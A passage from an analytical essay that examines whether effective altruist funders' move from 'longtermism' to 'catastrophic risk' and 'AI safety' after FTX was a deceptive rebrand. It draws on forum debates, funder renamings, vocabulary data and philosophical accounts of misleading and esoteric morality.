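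Shulman and Thornley published this advice under longtermism's own name and attached a condition, which counts against reading it as a way to disguise a philosophy. They want longtermists to commit, in politics, to a policy that passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. Longtermists may still argue openly for measures such as refuges, which do little for people now alive, but in their view governments should fund these only as far as the public is willing to pay.

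The condition limits what longtermists may ask for as well as how they ask for it. They may support only policies that would be worth the price to the voters whose lives they talk about, and outsiders can check whether they do. An advocate who talks about voters' lives but then lobbies for the underground colony has changed only the argument.

### Barnes's guess and the replies

On 27 November 2023 the effective altruist Tom Barnes wrote in a short note on the movement's forum that he was "mildly against" the shift from longtermism to global catastrophic risks, which he had noticed over about six months (Barnes 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*). Zabel's team had been renamed Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and Open Philanthropy's page confirms that it was formerly "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". The Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund,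 and Giving What We Can had started a fund called Risk and Resilience. Barnes guessed that these changes were "(almost entirely) driven by PR concerns about longtermism".

He objected to the change even though he expected it to bring more money and people into the work. He pointed out that talk of "catastrophic risk" blurs the line between disasters that humanity could recover from and those it couldn't, a distinction that matters enormously to many longtermists. He also thought it wrong to sell people on something for one reason without telling them that you want them to do it for another. If the motivation hadn't changed, dropping the word for marketing felt "somewhat deceptive". He found it disorienting that a community which had promoted *What We Owe the Future* so hard was now "essentially disowning the word longtermism" while hardly admitting it.

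Barnes made the rebrand charge more completely than any critic outside the movement had. He named the organisations, gave the old and new labels, proposed a reputational motive and explained what would make the change deceptive. But he didn't mention FTX. Longtermism had other opponents by 2023, including Torres, so an organisation could have been embarrassed by the word for reasons unrelated to Bankman-Fried.

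Vanessa, a technical AI safety researcher, objected that the phrase "PR concerns" made it sound as if everyone doing the work was a longtermist who talked about catastrophes to appeal to the public. She was not a longtermist herself, and she expected there to be more people like her. She thought the new wording would help build a broader coalition "in a very tangible sense".

Barnes asked whether someone who gave no weight to longtermism, and cared about everyone equally, would do more good by donating to AI safety than to global health or animal welfare. She thought they would. She added that even people who care mostly about their own group have reason to help, since a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would kill most of their group. Barnes suspected that reducing the suffering of farmed animals would do more good, but admitted that he hadn't done the calculation. Thornley and his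 critics had the same argument two years later.

Two people connected with the changes denied that public relations was the motive. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, said that its decision to replace "creating a better future" with "reducing global catastrophic risks" "really was not based on PR". The organisation wanted a category that donors with different values could support for different reasons. Townsend found longtermism compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it, so he had no obvious wish to make the trend look good. Yet he said that the category could include recommendations that make sense only to a longtermist. Unless each recommendation comes with its reasoning, a donor who wants to protect people now alive could fund one of those recommendations.

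Zabel replied that for her this wasn't "mostly a PR thing", and pointed out that she had drafted her argument in summer 2022, before FTX failed. The timing is strong evidence that the scandal did not give her the idea, but weaker evidence about why she published the argument in June 2023 or why her team changed its name. The published version mentions a "PR gap" that had once favoured effective altruism over existential risk and had since narrowed or vanished, so reputation did figure in her thinking.

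Zabel and Barnes disagreed about motive, a question that minutes or emails from the renaming might settle. Vanessa's disagreement with Barnes didn't depend on motive. She could accept that an organisation had changed its name out of embarrassment and still think the new name was right, because it described her and a longtermist colleague equally well. Barnes thought an accurate name wasn't enough, because recruits need to know the real aims of the people recruiting them.

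Vanessa is right as long as the concealed reason and the advertised one lead to the same decision. When a legislator votes on safety tests for powerful AI models, it matters little whether the campaigner is thinking of the legislator's grandchildren or of people born in a million years. But the two reasons can lead to different decisions when the choice is between a vaccine stockpile that could save hundreds of millions of people and a refuge from which a few thousand survivors might rebuild. Anyone asked to pay for such projects should therefore know which reason will decide between them.

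The commenter Arepo thought Barnes had picked the wrong target. Arepo doubted that much of a shift was happening, and considered the movement's earlier pitch "substantially more dishonest". Advocates had told people to worry about existential risk because it might kill them and everyone they knew. But some of those advocates took seriously only disasters that would kill all of humanity, or leave no more than about 0.01% alive, which is 800,000 of eight billion people. A disaster that spared two million would also kill nearly everyone their listeners knew, yet these advocates might care far less about preventing it. If the term "catastrophic risk" led longtermists to take such a disaster seriously, Arepo would consider that an improvement.

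### How much an insider's guess is worth

A damaging admission usually deserves more trust than an accusation, because people seldom invent embarrassing facts about their own side. Torres had argued for years that longtermists were marketing themselves, and risked nothing by adding another example. Barnes was writing for people he might have to work with, including some who had made the decisions he was questioning. He also knew the movement from inside and had talked to people who worked on these risks.

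All that is good reason to believe he was sincere, but not that he was right about what other people were thinking. He called his view a guess, and supported it with a list of new names and some unspecified conversations. He did not report that anyone responsible for a renaming had told him it was done for reputational reasons. MacAskill's 2019 post about defining longtermism is much better evidence of motive, because MacAskill was explaining his own choice.

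The note also partly served Barnes's interest. It embarrassed the movement, but he was arguing within the movement against the shift, and a public relations motive made the shift look worse. Zabel and Townsend knew far more about their own reasons than he did, but they had more to gain from denying that reputation was among them.

Olvera makes a similar guess about people who choose alarming words. One wing of AI safety puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%. After many conversations, Olvera thinks that more of that wing see a real but smaller chance and express certainty "to spur action". If that is true, some insiders overstate the risk they believe in, while others are accused of playing it down. But Olvera wants readers to stop judging the movement by this wing, and names nobody who admitted to exaggerating.

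### Objections to dropping "effective altruism"

Insiders have been harsher about attempts to escape the movement's name, which is a separate matter from replacing "longtermism". After FTX fell, someone on the forum predicted that effective altruism would need a rebranding. Another member called this "dishonest and dishonorable", and suspected that concern for the brand had contributed to the trouble, because people with doubts about Bankman-Fried might have kept quiet to protect the movement's name or to avoid punishment from others who wanted to protect it. Someone else pointed out that large companies rarely change their names after a scandal, since they would lose public recognition as well as disapproval.

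The exchange shows that at least one person expected a rebrand within weeks of the collapse and that others found the idea repugnant. But because they were arguing about a proposal, it can't show that anyone carried it out.

A 2025 forum essay described the Anthropic leaders' answers about effective altruism as typical. Before November 2022, people had happily called themselves effective altruists. Afterwards many became "EA adjacent", though they had the same friends and did the same work. The writer blamed a kind of trauma. The movement had lost more than half its expected funding within days, and its members came to feel that everyone held them responsible, though most outsiders barely knew they existed. The writer thought it acceptable to drop the name and talk about AI safety without it, and objected only when people answered a direct question evasively.

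That makes embarrassment over FTX the cause, which Barnes had not done. Other members explained their own behaviour differently. One had stopped using the label out of disappointment with the movement's leaders. Another said that many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes had avoided the label before 2020. A third found it hard to know the real reason, since worry about future jobs, the wish to persuade someone and an unconscious concern for status all favoured avoiding the label, and it was tempting to call the result strategy. If people are this unsure of their own motives, Barnes's guess about his colleagues and their denials both deserve somewhat less weight.

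The same writer later wrote an essay about what the movement was losing, describing a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The essay centres on a retreat run by a local group that had taken a neutral name but kept roughly the same causes. Only three or four of the 25 people there were vegetarian, where the writer would once have expected about 70%, and the audience responded to a talk on earning to give with polite incomprehension. The writer labels the story as fictionalised, so it can illustrate a trend but can't serve as a documented case.

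The essay accepts that a broad alliance may need a label without negative associations. It also reports the reply of the people it criticises, who say the new names are more honest because the groups had long measured their success by how many people took up careers in AI and were now saying so. The writer answers that the groups had also wanted people to work out for themselves how to do the most good, and that some might rightly have chosen animals or global health.

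The writer worries most that newcomers will take the neutral words literally. The introductory reading for one AI safety course covered discrimination, copyright and the exploitation of workers before the risks the writer considered real. More than once the writer met someone who had finished the course and seemed unaware that extinction was a concern. Organisers could assume that such people would learn this once they had jobs in the field. Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt would recognise that plan, but the writer doubts that it will work. New staff bring their own concerns, the organisations gain influence by working on respectable problems, and after some years the founders may come to mean by "AI safety" roughly what newcomers always thought it meant.

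## What changed after FTX and what stayed the same

Barnes and his colleagues disagreed about motives, which outsiders can't observe. But grant reports, job advertisements and old web pages are dated, so anyone can use them to work out when people adopted each word and what else they changed at the time.

### The order of events

- 2008: Bostrom and Cirkovic published *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
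- 2016: Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because doing so let it finish sooner.
- 2017: MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism".
- 11 February 2022: Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, urged effective altruists to leave longtermism out of their introductory pitch.
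- 6 April 2022: Scott Alexander made a similar proposal in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*.
- 31 August 2022: A member of the Effective Altruism Forum argued that "effective altruism" was no longer the right name for the movement.
- 26 October 2022: The charity Founders Pledge announced a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.
- November 2022: FTX filed for bankruptcy on the 11th, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th.
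- 30 May 2023: The heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.
- 29 September 2023: By this date Open Philanthropy had renamed its Longtermism team.
- 27 November 2023: By this date the Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy changed its own name to Coefficient Giving.

Both of the supposedly new phrases were years old when FTX failed, though the collapse may have led people to use them more. Anthropic had been calling itself an AI safety company since 2021.

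### What people proposed before the collapse

Nanda had just started work at Anthropic when he wrote his post, and he already called his field "AI Safety". He thought recruiters could do without most moral philosophy if they persuaded people that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that a biological disaster has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. With eight billion people alive, those minimums come to 80 million and eight million expected deaths. Nanda's own estimate for AI was probably 10 to 20%. He also cared less than longtermists do about whether a disaster killed everybody or "only" ended civilisation, since he wanted to prevent both.

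Alexander's argument was similar. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052, soon enough to kill most readers under 50. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias made the case to a wider audience that existential risk seems worth reducing even without big philosophical ideas.

These proposals explain only part of the later change in vocabulary. Nanda and Alexander wanted people to say "existential risk" instead of "longtermism", but the funders who dropped "longtermism" in 2023 mostly chose "catastrophic risk". A critic could reasonably suspect that the scandal explains the difference, since commentators had been joking about the existential risk to the Future Fund.

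But the preference for "catastrophic" is older than the scandal. Around the time his book came out, MacAskill said in a reply to Alexander that the research organisation Rethink Priorities had tested various messages on the educated public. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk" as names for the danger. So anyone who wanted a popular phrase had a reason to choose "catastrophic" months before Bankman-Fried's arrest, and that reason, though reputational, had nothing to do with FTX. The same research gave little reason to talk about AI, which came last of about ten dangers when people said how much the government should prepare for each. MacAskill still leaned towards "longtermism", because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

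People were also arguing about honesty before the collapse. The forum member who wanted a new name for the movement in August 2022 thought preventing existential risk should become a separate cause from charity for the poor. One commenter worried that playing down the connection would be "almost intellectually dishonest", because so many people had come to worry about extinction by asking how to do the most good. Barnes made a similar objection fifteen months later.

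Before the collapse in 2022, however, the movement's organisations were still adopting the word that a few individuals wanted to abandon. Alexander wrote his post because "long-termism" was taking up a growing share of the movement's branding, and Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can's *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* supports his observation, since it used the word to name a new fund. Within a year of the collapse, the organisations had come to agree with those individuals. The scandal may well have helped persuade them, though it didn't give them the idea.

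### The funders' new names

Open Philanthropy renamed its Longtermism team the Global Catastrophic Risks team, and its recruitment page mentioned the old name without explaining the change. Giving What We Can had given a reason for the Longtermism Fund's new name, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which was that it wanted to suit donors with different values. It had also helped to run the fund. According to its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, it stepped back from that role in November 2023 to judge the fund more impartially, but this doesn't explain the new name.

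Open Philanthropy's decision mattered most of these. The organization supplied around 60% of the money the movement spent in 2021, according to *EA is more than longtermism*, so grant applicants had good reason to learn its vocabulary.

Open Philanthropy had changed a similar label before. In 2021 it promoted Alexander Berger, who ran its work on poverty and health, and stopped calling that work "near-termist". It chose "Global Health and Wellbeing" instead, partly because it felt the phrase pointed to the outcomes the work was trying to achieve. "Global Catastrophic Risks" similarly names what the other half of the organisation is trying to prevent and leaves out the philosophy. Open Philanthropy might therefore have replaced "longtermism" even without a scandal. But it could have changed both labels in 2021, and it kept "longtermism" until after FTX.

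The Emerging Challenges Fund changed its language in stages. An older version of Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page used the fund's new name but kept the old vocabulary, describing its work as reducing "existential and catastrophic risks" to "safeguard the long-term future". A newer version says that the fund addresses "global security risks from emerging technologies". That version links to the fund's annual report for 2024, so it dates from about two years after FTX's collapse or later. By then "security" was a common term in Washington, where advocates were trying to win over national-security hawks, so FTX is a less likely explanation for the new description than for the new name.

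### People kept talking about extinction

The best-known AI safety document of 2023 warned of extinction, which would have been a strange choice if the aim had been to stop the public from associating the field with the end of the world. The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on 30 May, six months after FTX failed. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton.

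Later campaigns were no less open about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares put "everyone dies" in the title of their 2025 book. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme technological risks, organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and listed human extinction among the reasons for it. By October 2026 Olvera was complaining that a movement which had paid for bed nets "is now known for saying AI will kill us all".

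Staff at the renamed Open Philanthropy team also referred to existential risk. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) invited people to apply for jobs under the team's new name and said her group wanted to reduce "AI x-risk". The recruitment page listed "significant familiarity with potential existential risks from AI" among the qualifications for one senior post.

Funders dropped the label "longtermism", but company heads and campaigners kept warning of extinction, often more loudly than before. The common description of the shift, that people stopped saying both "longtermism" and "existential risk", is therefore too broad. The May 2023 statement doesn't mention future generations, and people could sign it without caring about them. Nanda and Alexander had recommended making the case this way the year before.

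The public warnings about extinction did leave out existential catastrophes that people would survive. Barnes worried about a related omission. If humanity avoids extinction but achieves only 1% of what it could have, a longtermist would see 99 times as much value in closing the remaining gap as in having survived. Yet an organisation that talks only about preventing catastrophes has no obvious reason to work on closing that gap.

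### Counting the words

There seems to be no published count of how often the same organisations wrote "longtermism", "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" before and after November 2022. Anyone with access to archived web pages could make one, and it would test the charge's first claim better than more examples chosen by either side.

The closest substitute comes from topic tags on the Effective Altruism Forum. One member downloaded every post from September 2014 to June 2023 and charted the fifty most common tags. The share of posts about AI safety began to rise around autumn 2021, a year before FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release. The tag "AI risk" was briefly popular in mid-2022 before "AI safety" replaced it. The member didn't know why, and a moderator merging the two tags could have caused the same pattern.

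In a follow-up, the same member found that "AI safety" was the most common tag from March 2023 onwards. The member thought this was probably because, that month, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. "Existential risk" was still the fourth most common tag on posts from 2023. "Longtermism" wasn't in the top ten, but the follow-up has no matching list for 2022, so it doesn't show whether the tag had become less common.

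Tags are also an imperfect guide to vocabulary because they record what a post is about. A post about engineered pandemics might carry the tag without using the word "existential".

The number of forum posts peaked in August 2022, when MacAskill's publicity campaign was putting "longtermism" in front of millions of people. The word would probably have become less common after that autumn even without the fraud, so a comparison that starts then can't separate the effect of the scandal from the end of the campaign. A researcher would also need figures from 2020 and 2021.

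Later data can't fill the gap. Matt Brooks built a tool that charts keywords on the forum, but it covers only 2024 and 2025. He noticed that "nematode" was more popular than "existential risk" in July 2025, and attributed this to people who care about the suffering of tiny animals becoming more vocal. A reader who didn't know how common either term was in 2021 could easily mistake this for evidence of retreat.

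Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers covers the right years, but they sorted the papers by subject, not by which of these words the researchers used.

### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

ChatGPT was released nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so almost any change that followed one also followed the other. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before the release and the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Coverage rose tenfold after the release. Journalists also wrote more about what experts and political leaders thought of AI, and they linked it more closely with danger.

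Ryazanov and colleagues used software that identifies types of statement, such as warnings, along with who makes them and what they are about. They didn't count phrases like "existential risk", and they don't claim to have proved that ChatGPT caused the change in language. They also had to leave out the *New York Times* and other paywalled newspapers, which politicians and donors are likely to read. But a tenfold increase in half a year is enough to explain why people who had worked on AI for years began to describe their work by its subject. Strangers were now asking them about AI, so they no longer needed a philosophical argument to interest people in it.

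*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified Swedish articles about AI by the type of risk they discussed, if any. The number of articles jumped from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks, which included extinction from artificial general intelligence, rose more modestly. Most articles didn't argue about risk at all. If coverage elsewhere followed the same pattern, the boom gave "AI safety" a large new audience that didn't think first of extinction.

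The two explanations predict different changes in vocabulary. If ChatGPT was the cause, people should have talked more about AI, but a biosecurity researcher would have had no reason to stop saying "longtermism". Embarrassment about longtermism should have affected everyone who had used the word, whether they worked on AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons. Both causes seem to have played a part. The rise of "AI safety" had begun before either event and accelerated with GPT-4, which fits the technological explanation. But embarrassment is a much better explanation for Open Philanthropy's new name, which covered pandemics as well as AI, and for that of the Emerging Challenges Fund, which also pays for work on nuclear weapons.

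Progress in AI may explain part of the change in vocabulary. In her reply to Barnes, Zabel wrote that the prospect of powerful AI arriving sooner had moved her substantially towards "global catastrophic risk" and away from "longtermism". Progress in AI could therefore have led a team that also worked on pandemics to change its name.

The timing of the renamings doesn't settle whether the FTX scandal caused them. Five weeks after the bankruptcy, the Longtermism Fund announced its first grants under that name. On 30 January 2023, Karnofsky (2023) used "longtermist" in a headline, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. If embarrassment was the cause, it took some months to have an effect, and Barnes noticed the shift only from about May 2023. By then GPT-4 was out and the statement on extinction was about to appear. On the other hand, large organisations rarely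 rename anything quickly, and Bankman-Fried's trial put him back in the news that October. The scandal could have given people a reason to avoid the old word while the AI boom made the new ones easy to understand, in which case neither explains the whole change.

### Whether money and staff moved with the words

The collapse changed funding a great deal. The Future Fund's grants stopped, and in November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out a new standard for grants. Open Philanthropy (2023) wrote that it was looking at more opportunities than the year before "in a space with less total funding".

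Its priorities and outlook changed much less. The renamed team worked on AI, biosecurity, recruitment and the question of which catastrophic risks to fund next. Its programme on AI policy alone aimed to give away more than $100 million a year. The job description for that programme required applicants to be broadly sympathetic to its premises, and the suggested reading included Karnofsky's essays on why this might be the most important century in human history.

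The Longtermism Fund is small enough to follow grant by grant. According to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) report, its first round was worth $175,000:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence | $70,000 |
| SecureBio, which works on biosecurity | $60,000 |
| Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team | $30,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks, for work on nuclear weapons policy | $15,000 |

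Under its new name, the fund still concentrates on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy, as Longview Philanthropy told donors. Of the first-round grants, only the one to the longtermism team, about a sixth of the total, would look out of place in a fund for "global security risks". In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, according to Longview, an average of about $690 each. The growth since the first round doesn't show that the new name attracted donors, because that round drew on only a few months of donations.

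Whether the staff stayed the same is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy had nearly doubled in size during 2022 and had hired over 30 more people by September 2023, so more than half of its employees had probably arrived since the beginning of 2022. Its leadership also changed. Berger and Karnofsky had been joint chief executives, with Karnofsky in charge of the causes aimed at the very long-run future. In autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy announced in its newsletter that Berger was now sole chief executive and that Karnofsky had become director of AI strategy. Berger, who had led the work on global health, may have been less attached to the word "longtermism". That would be a sincere reason for the new name, though there is no direct evidence for it.

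Open Philanthropy later changed the name of its programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", at some point between autumn 2023 and November 2025. It openly gave a reputational reason: some people had mistaken it for an opponent of technological progress, and it wanted to correct them. In the clearest statement of continuity, it also told readers of the forum LessWrong that its views on the likelihood of losing control of AI had not changed, and that human extinction by that route was "scarily plausible". Most of the money would still go towards preventing catastrophes.

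That announcement fits the second and third claims of the rebrand charge almost word for word, since reputation was one of the motives and the beliefs stayed the same. But the funder wanted to correct the impression that it opposed AI, which has nothing to do with Bankman-Fried, and it published both facts itself. It also said that it might fund work on making the future much better as well as on avoiding disaster. Barnes had feared that the language of catastrophic risk would crowd out the first kind of work, but at this funder the language did not determine the priorities.

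The last renaming followed the same pattern. *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (November 2025) reported that Open Philanthropy, which had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, was becoming Coefficient Giving. When asked whether the organization's relationship with effective altruism would change, a Coefficient Giving staff member answered "Nope" and said the rest of its grantmaking strategy wasn't affected either.

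Nobody seems to have compared the funders' whole portfolio before and after 2022 to see whether a larger share now goes to work on disasters that humanity would survive. That comparison would be the best test of whether "catastrophic" describes a wider concern than "existential" did. The evidence so far is that the same funders kept supporting the same few causes and said they were doing so.

### How much continuity proves

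Critics tend to treat this continuity as proof of bad faith. An illustration with invented numbers shows why it is nothing of the kind.

If an organisation drops the term "longtermism" but keeps the same staff, that continuity is only weak evidence that the change was an evasive rebrand rather than a sincere reframing. An evasive organisation would almost certainly keep its staff, but a sincere one probably would too, since people who find a better description of their work don't usually dismiss their colleagues. Suppose the chances of keeping the staff are 95% for an evasive organisation and 90% for a sincere one, and that the two explanations seemed equally likely at first. Learning that the staff are the same then raises the probability of an evasive rebrand from 50% to 95 ÷ (95 + 90), or 51.4%.

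More facts of this kind don't help much. Suppose five of them, about the staff, the funder, the office, the grants and the research agenda, each favour evasion by the same narrow margin. If they were independent, together they would raise the probability of evasion only to about 57%. The true figure would be lower because they aren't independent. An organisation that keeps its funder will usually keep its staff and agenda too.

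Now suppose someone leaks a private memo in which the director says the only reason for the change is to escape the association with Bankman-Fried, and that the organisation should avoid telling donors its aims are the same. Perhaps one in five evasive organisations would put this in writing, compared with perhaps one in a hundred sincere ones. Starting again from 50%, the memo alone raises the probability of evasion to about 95%.

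No such memo has surfaced from any of the funders discussed here, but that is only weak evidence in their favour. If outsiders could read every file and found no memo, the probability of a rebrand would fall from 50% to about 45%. But outsiders can't read every file, and if only one such memo in ten would ever leak, finding none so far lowers it only to 49.5%.

The one internal memo available is evidence against the charge. Zabel's argument for talking less about longtermism began as a note to people attending a retreat in July 2022, four months before the collapse. But she was advising recruiters on how to approach newcomers, and her memo doesn't show why Open Philanthropy renamed its teams the following year. A document from that decision would be better evidence than unchanged staff lists.

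## When choosing words for an audience becomes evasion

The rebrand charge's fourth claim is that the new words misled people. Checking that "catastrophic risk" is an accurate phrase can't settle this, because speakers can mislead an audience while saying only true things. They can also leave out a great deal without misleading anyone.

### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which you lie when you tell someone something you believe is false and mean them to believe it. Saying "catastrophic risk" instead of "longtermism" is hardly ever a lie in this sense, because the people who made the change believe that AI or a pandemic could cause a catastrophe.

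People can also mislead with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. Now suppose a legislator asks an adviser whether she thinks AI will wipe out humanity. If she thinks it will, but truthfully replies that her institute works on stopping terrorists from using chatbots to make biological weapons, she is paltering too.

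If the legislator never asks, and the adviser just talks about terrorists, she has left out a motive. The legislator may wrongly conclude that terrorism is the adviser's main worry, or may never wonder what that worry is. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes believing that the capital of Estonia is Riga from not knowing what the capital is. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant, without giving them a false belief, counts as deception.

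Silence looks worse when the listener has good reason to expect the information. A review of *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses the philosopher Thomas Carson's example of a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money but doesn't mention it. Carson calls this deception. The reviewer doubts it, because failing in a professional duty doesn't prove that the adviser meant her client to believe anything false.

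That doubt matters less for a renamed fund than for the tax adviser's conscience. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional acts and "mislead" for accidental ones too, and Carson also separates the two in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*. A fund could therefore mislead its donors by changing its name even if its managers meant well. It also doesn't help the managers much that the new name is true, since philosophers dispute whether lying is worse than misleading, according to PhilPapers' *Lying vs Misleading*.

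Another practice is choosing common ground, where a speaker with several reasons for a policy gives the one the audience shares. The political philosopher John Rawls thought citizens should do this when they propose to use the power of the state. *Motive Matters* (Neblo 2014) explains the idea with the example of a Catholic who opposes abortion. On this view, she shouldn't cite the pope, whose authority many voters reject, but she can cite the value of human life, which nearly everyone accepts. She isn't hiding her religion by leaving out the pope. MacAskill's 2019 decision to promote a weaker definition of longtermism was similar in one respect, since anyone who believed the stronger claim also believed the weaker one.

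### Does effective altruism work better in private?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, judged actions by how much happiness they produce. In a passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he concluded that it may be right to do and privately recommend "what it would not be right to advocate openly". He feared that ordinary people would apply utilitarian calculations badly, or lose respect for useful rules if they saw others breaking them. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet.

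The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He meant officials who teach simple rules to the people they govern and exempt themselves. *Secrecy in consequentialism*, by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, defends Sidgwick, and Singer has since argued that the colonial arrogance isn't essential to the idea.

Singer gave an example to the podcaster Joe Walker, in an interview excerpted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. People in rich countries might do most good by giving away far more than 10% of their income, but asking for 10% may raise more money. Suppose that 1,000 people each earn $50,000. If 300 of them would give 10% but only 50 would give 40%, the modest request raises $1.5 million and the demanding one $1 million. Singer would be content to publicise the lower figure if the facts were like this. But he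 would tell anyone who asked "why 10%?" that he had chosen it to suit the general public, and that giving more would be better. (He no longer recommends a flat 10%, and his own scale rises to a third of income for high earners.)

Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, asks whether effective altruism is esoteric, meaning that it does more good if its followers don't make their full reasoning public. Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who is sympathetic to the movement, thinks the question is harder for effective altruists than for utilitarians. A moral theory might be true even if nobody should believe it, but Sebo understands effective altruism as a practical project, which would have no point if nobody should take it up.

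Sebo describes three ways in which effective altruism might be esoteric. First, its aim might be so remote from its daily work that the aim practically disappears. He compares this to people who meet to look at planets through telescopes but call themselves the string theory club, because string theory may underlie astronomy. New members of such a club would feel misled. Second, most people might do harm if they tried to do the most good, in which case the few who could do it well might have to deceive everyone else. Third, perhaps nobody can do it well, in which case effective altruists would have to deceive themselves too.

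Sebo hypothesizes that effective altruism is partly esoteric in all three ways and that this is not particularly troubling. Researchers should sometimes conceal facts about AI or biology that would help an attacker. Moral ideas can also be dangerous, since someone might use longtermism to excuse definite harm to people alive now for a possible benefit to far more people later. Sebo recommends presenting such ideas alongside respect for rights and other limits, and thinks effective altruists can do this while remaining honest. He admits that he hasn't fully defended the hypothesis, and that whether the movement is esoteric in some worse way is still an open question.

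Sebo's argument justifies dropping the word "longtermism" less than it might seem to. Withholding the recipe for a deadly virus protects the public, but a fund that hides how it chooses its grants is mainly protecting itself. Sebo also wants people to hear about longtermism together with its limits, and an organisation that just stops using the word explains neither the idea nor its limits.

His string theory club analogy suggests when a new name is an improvement. If a fund's managers rarely think about the far future when they choose grants, "longtermism" was misleading and they were right to drop it. If they think about it constantly, the new name hides how they choose, as if an astronomy club's officers used string theory to decide where to point the telescope. Supporters may like most of the grants and still not understand why the fund never supports some kinds of work.

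In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) gives a reason to tell taxpayers whom a policy is meant to benefit. A moral theory implies that some people should bear burdens for the benefit of others. Cholbi argues that whether a burden is justified depends partly on how things look to the person bearing it, who must therefore be able to examine the whole theory. The argument is about moral theories, not campaign slogans, but it applies fairly naturally to taxes. Taxpayers can't judge whether an underground refuge is worth its price if nobody tells them whom it is for.

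*Publicity in morality* reports that even de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who defend some secrecy, accept that there are strong reasons to be open about ethics in most circumstances.

### Two questions and three listeners

One half of a usable test for evasion is whether speakers disclose their further beliefs when asked, as Singer is willing to do. The other half is whether learning those beliefs would change the listener's decision. If it wouldn't, leaving them out does no harm. If it would, a speaker who dodges the question is being evasive, which is why critics seized on the Anthropic leaders' answers about effective altruism.

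A speaker who would answer honestly but is never asked falls between choosing words for an audience and evasion. Listeners who have never heard of longtermism won't think to ask about it. A speaker who knows this, and knows that the answer would change the listeners' decision, ought to raise the subject.

A legislator might support a law that makes companies selling synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. The law protects voters from ordinary outbreaks and from extinction, so learning that its advocate cares mostly about extinction should make no difference to the legislator.

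An advocate's choice of which reasons to give would matter if the government could afford only one of two programmes. Suppose faster vaccine production would save 100,000 lives in expectation, all of them in pandemics that humanity would survive. A programme against engineered viruses would cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 200,000, saving an expected 40,000 of the eight billion people now alive. A legislator who cares about those people should choose the vaccines. An advocate who also expects a trillion future people credits the second programme with another five million lives and prefers it. If she recommends it only by saying, truthfully, that it would save tens of thousands of lives, the legislator will choose it even though it saves fewer of the people the legislator cares about.

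Neblo proposes a requirement that would rule this out. Before making a public argument, people should ask what they would recommend if they set aside the beliefs that others don't share. If their recommendation would change, they should support the policy that the shared reasons favour. The advocate would then have to recommend the vaccines. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit condition has much the same effect. The advocate could still argue openly for the other programme on behalf of future people, because the legislator would then know what she was asking for.

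Suppose a legislator supports a bill requiring AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and report accidents. The bill's advocate also hopes to protect a vast future civilisation, but that needn't affect the legislator's vote, because the two share the kind of common ground Rawls had in mind.

Other beliefs could matter more to this legislator. The advocate might regard the bill as a first step towards halting AI development everywhere, or might hope that AI systems will eventually replace us. If the bill says exactly what companies must do, these beliefs matter little, because the legislator can pass it and reject the next one. They matter much more if the bill creates an agency with power to decide which models are too dangerous to release and the advocate's colleagues are likely to run it, because the legislator would then be voting for their judgement as well as for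 a set of rules.

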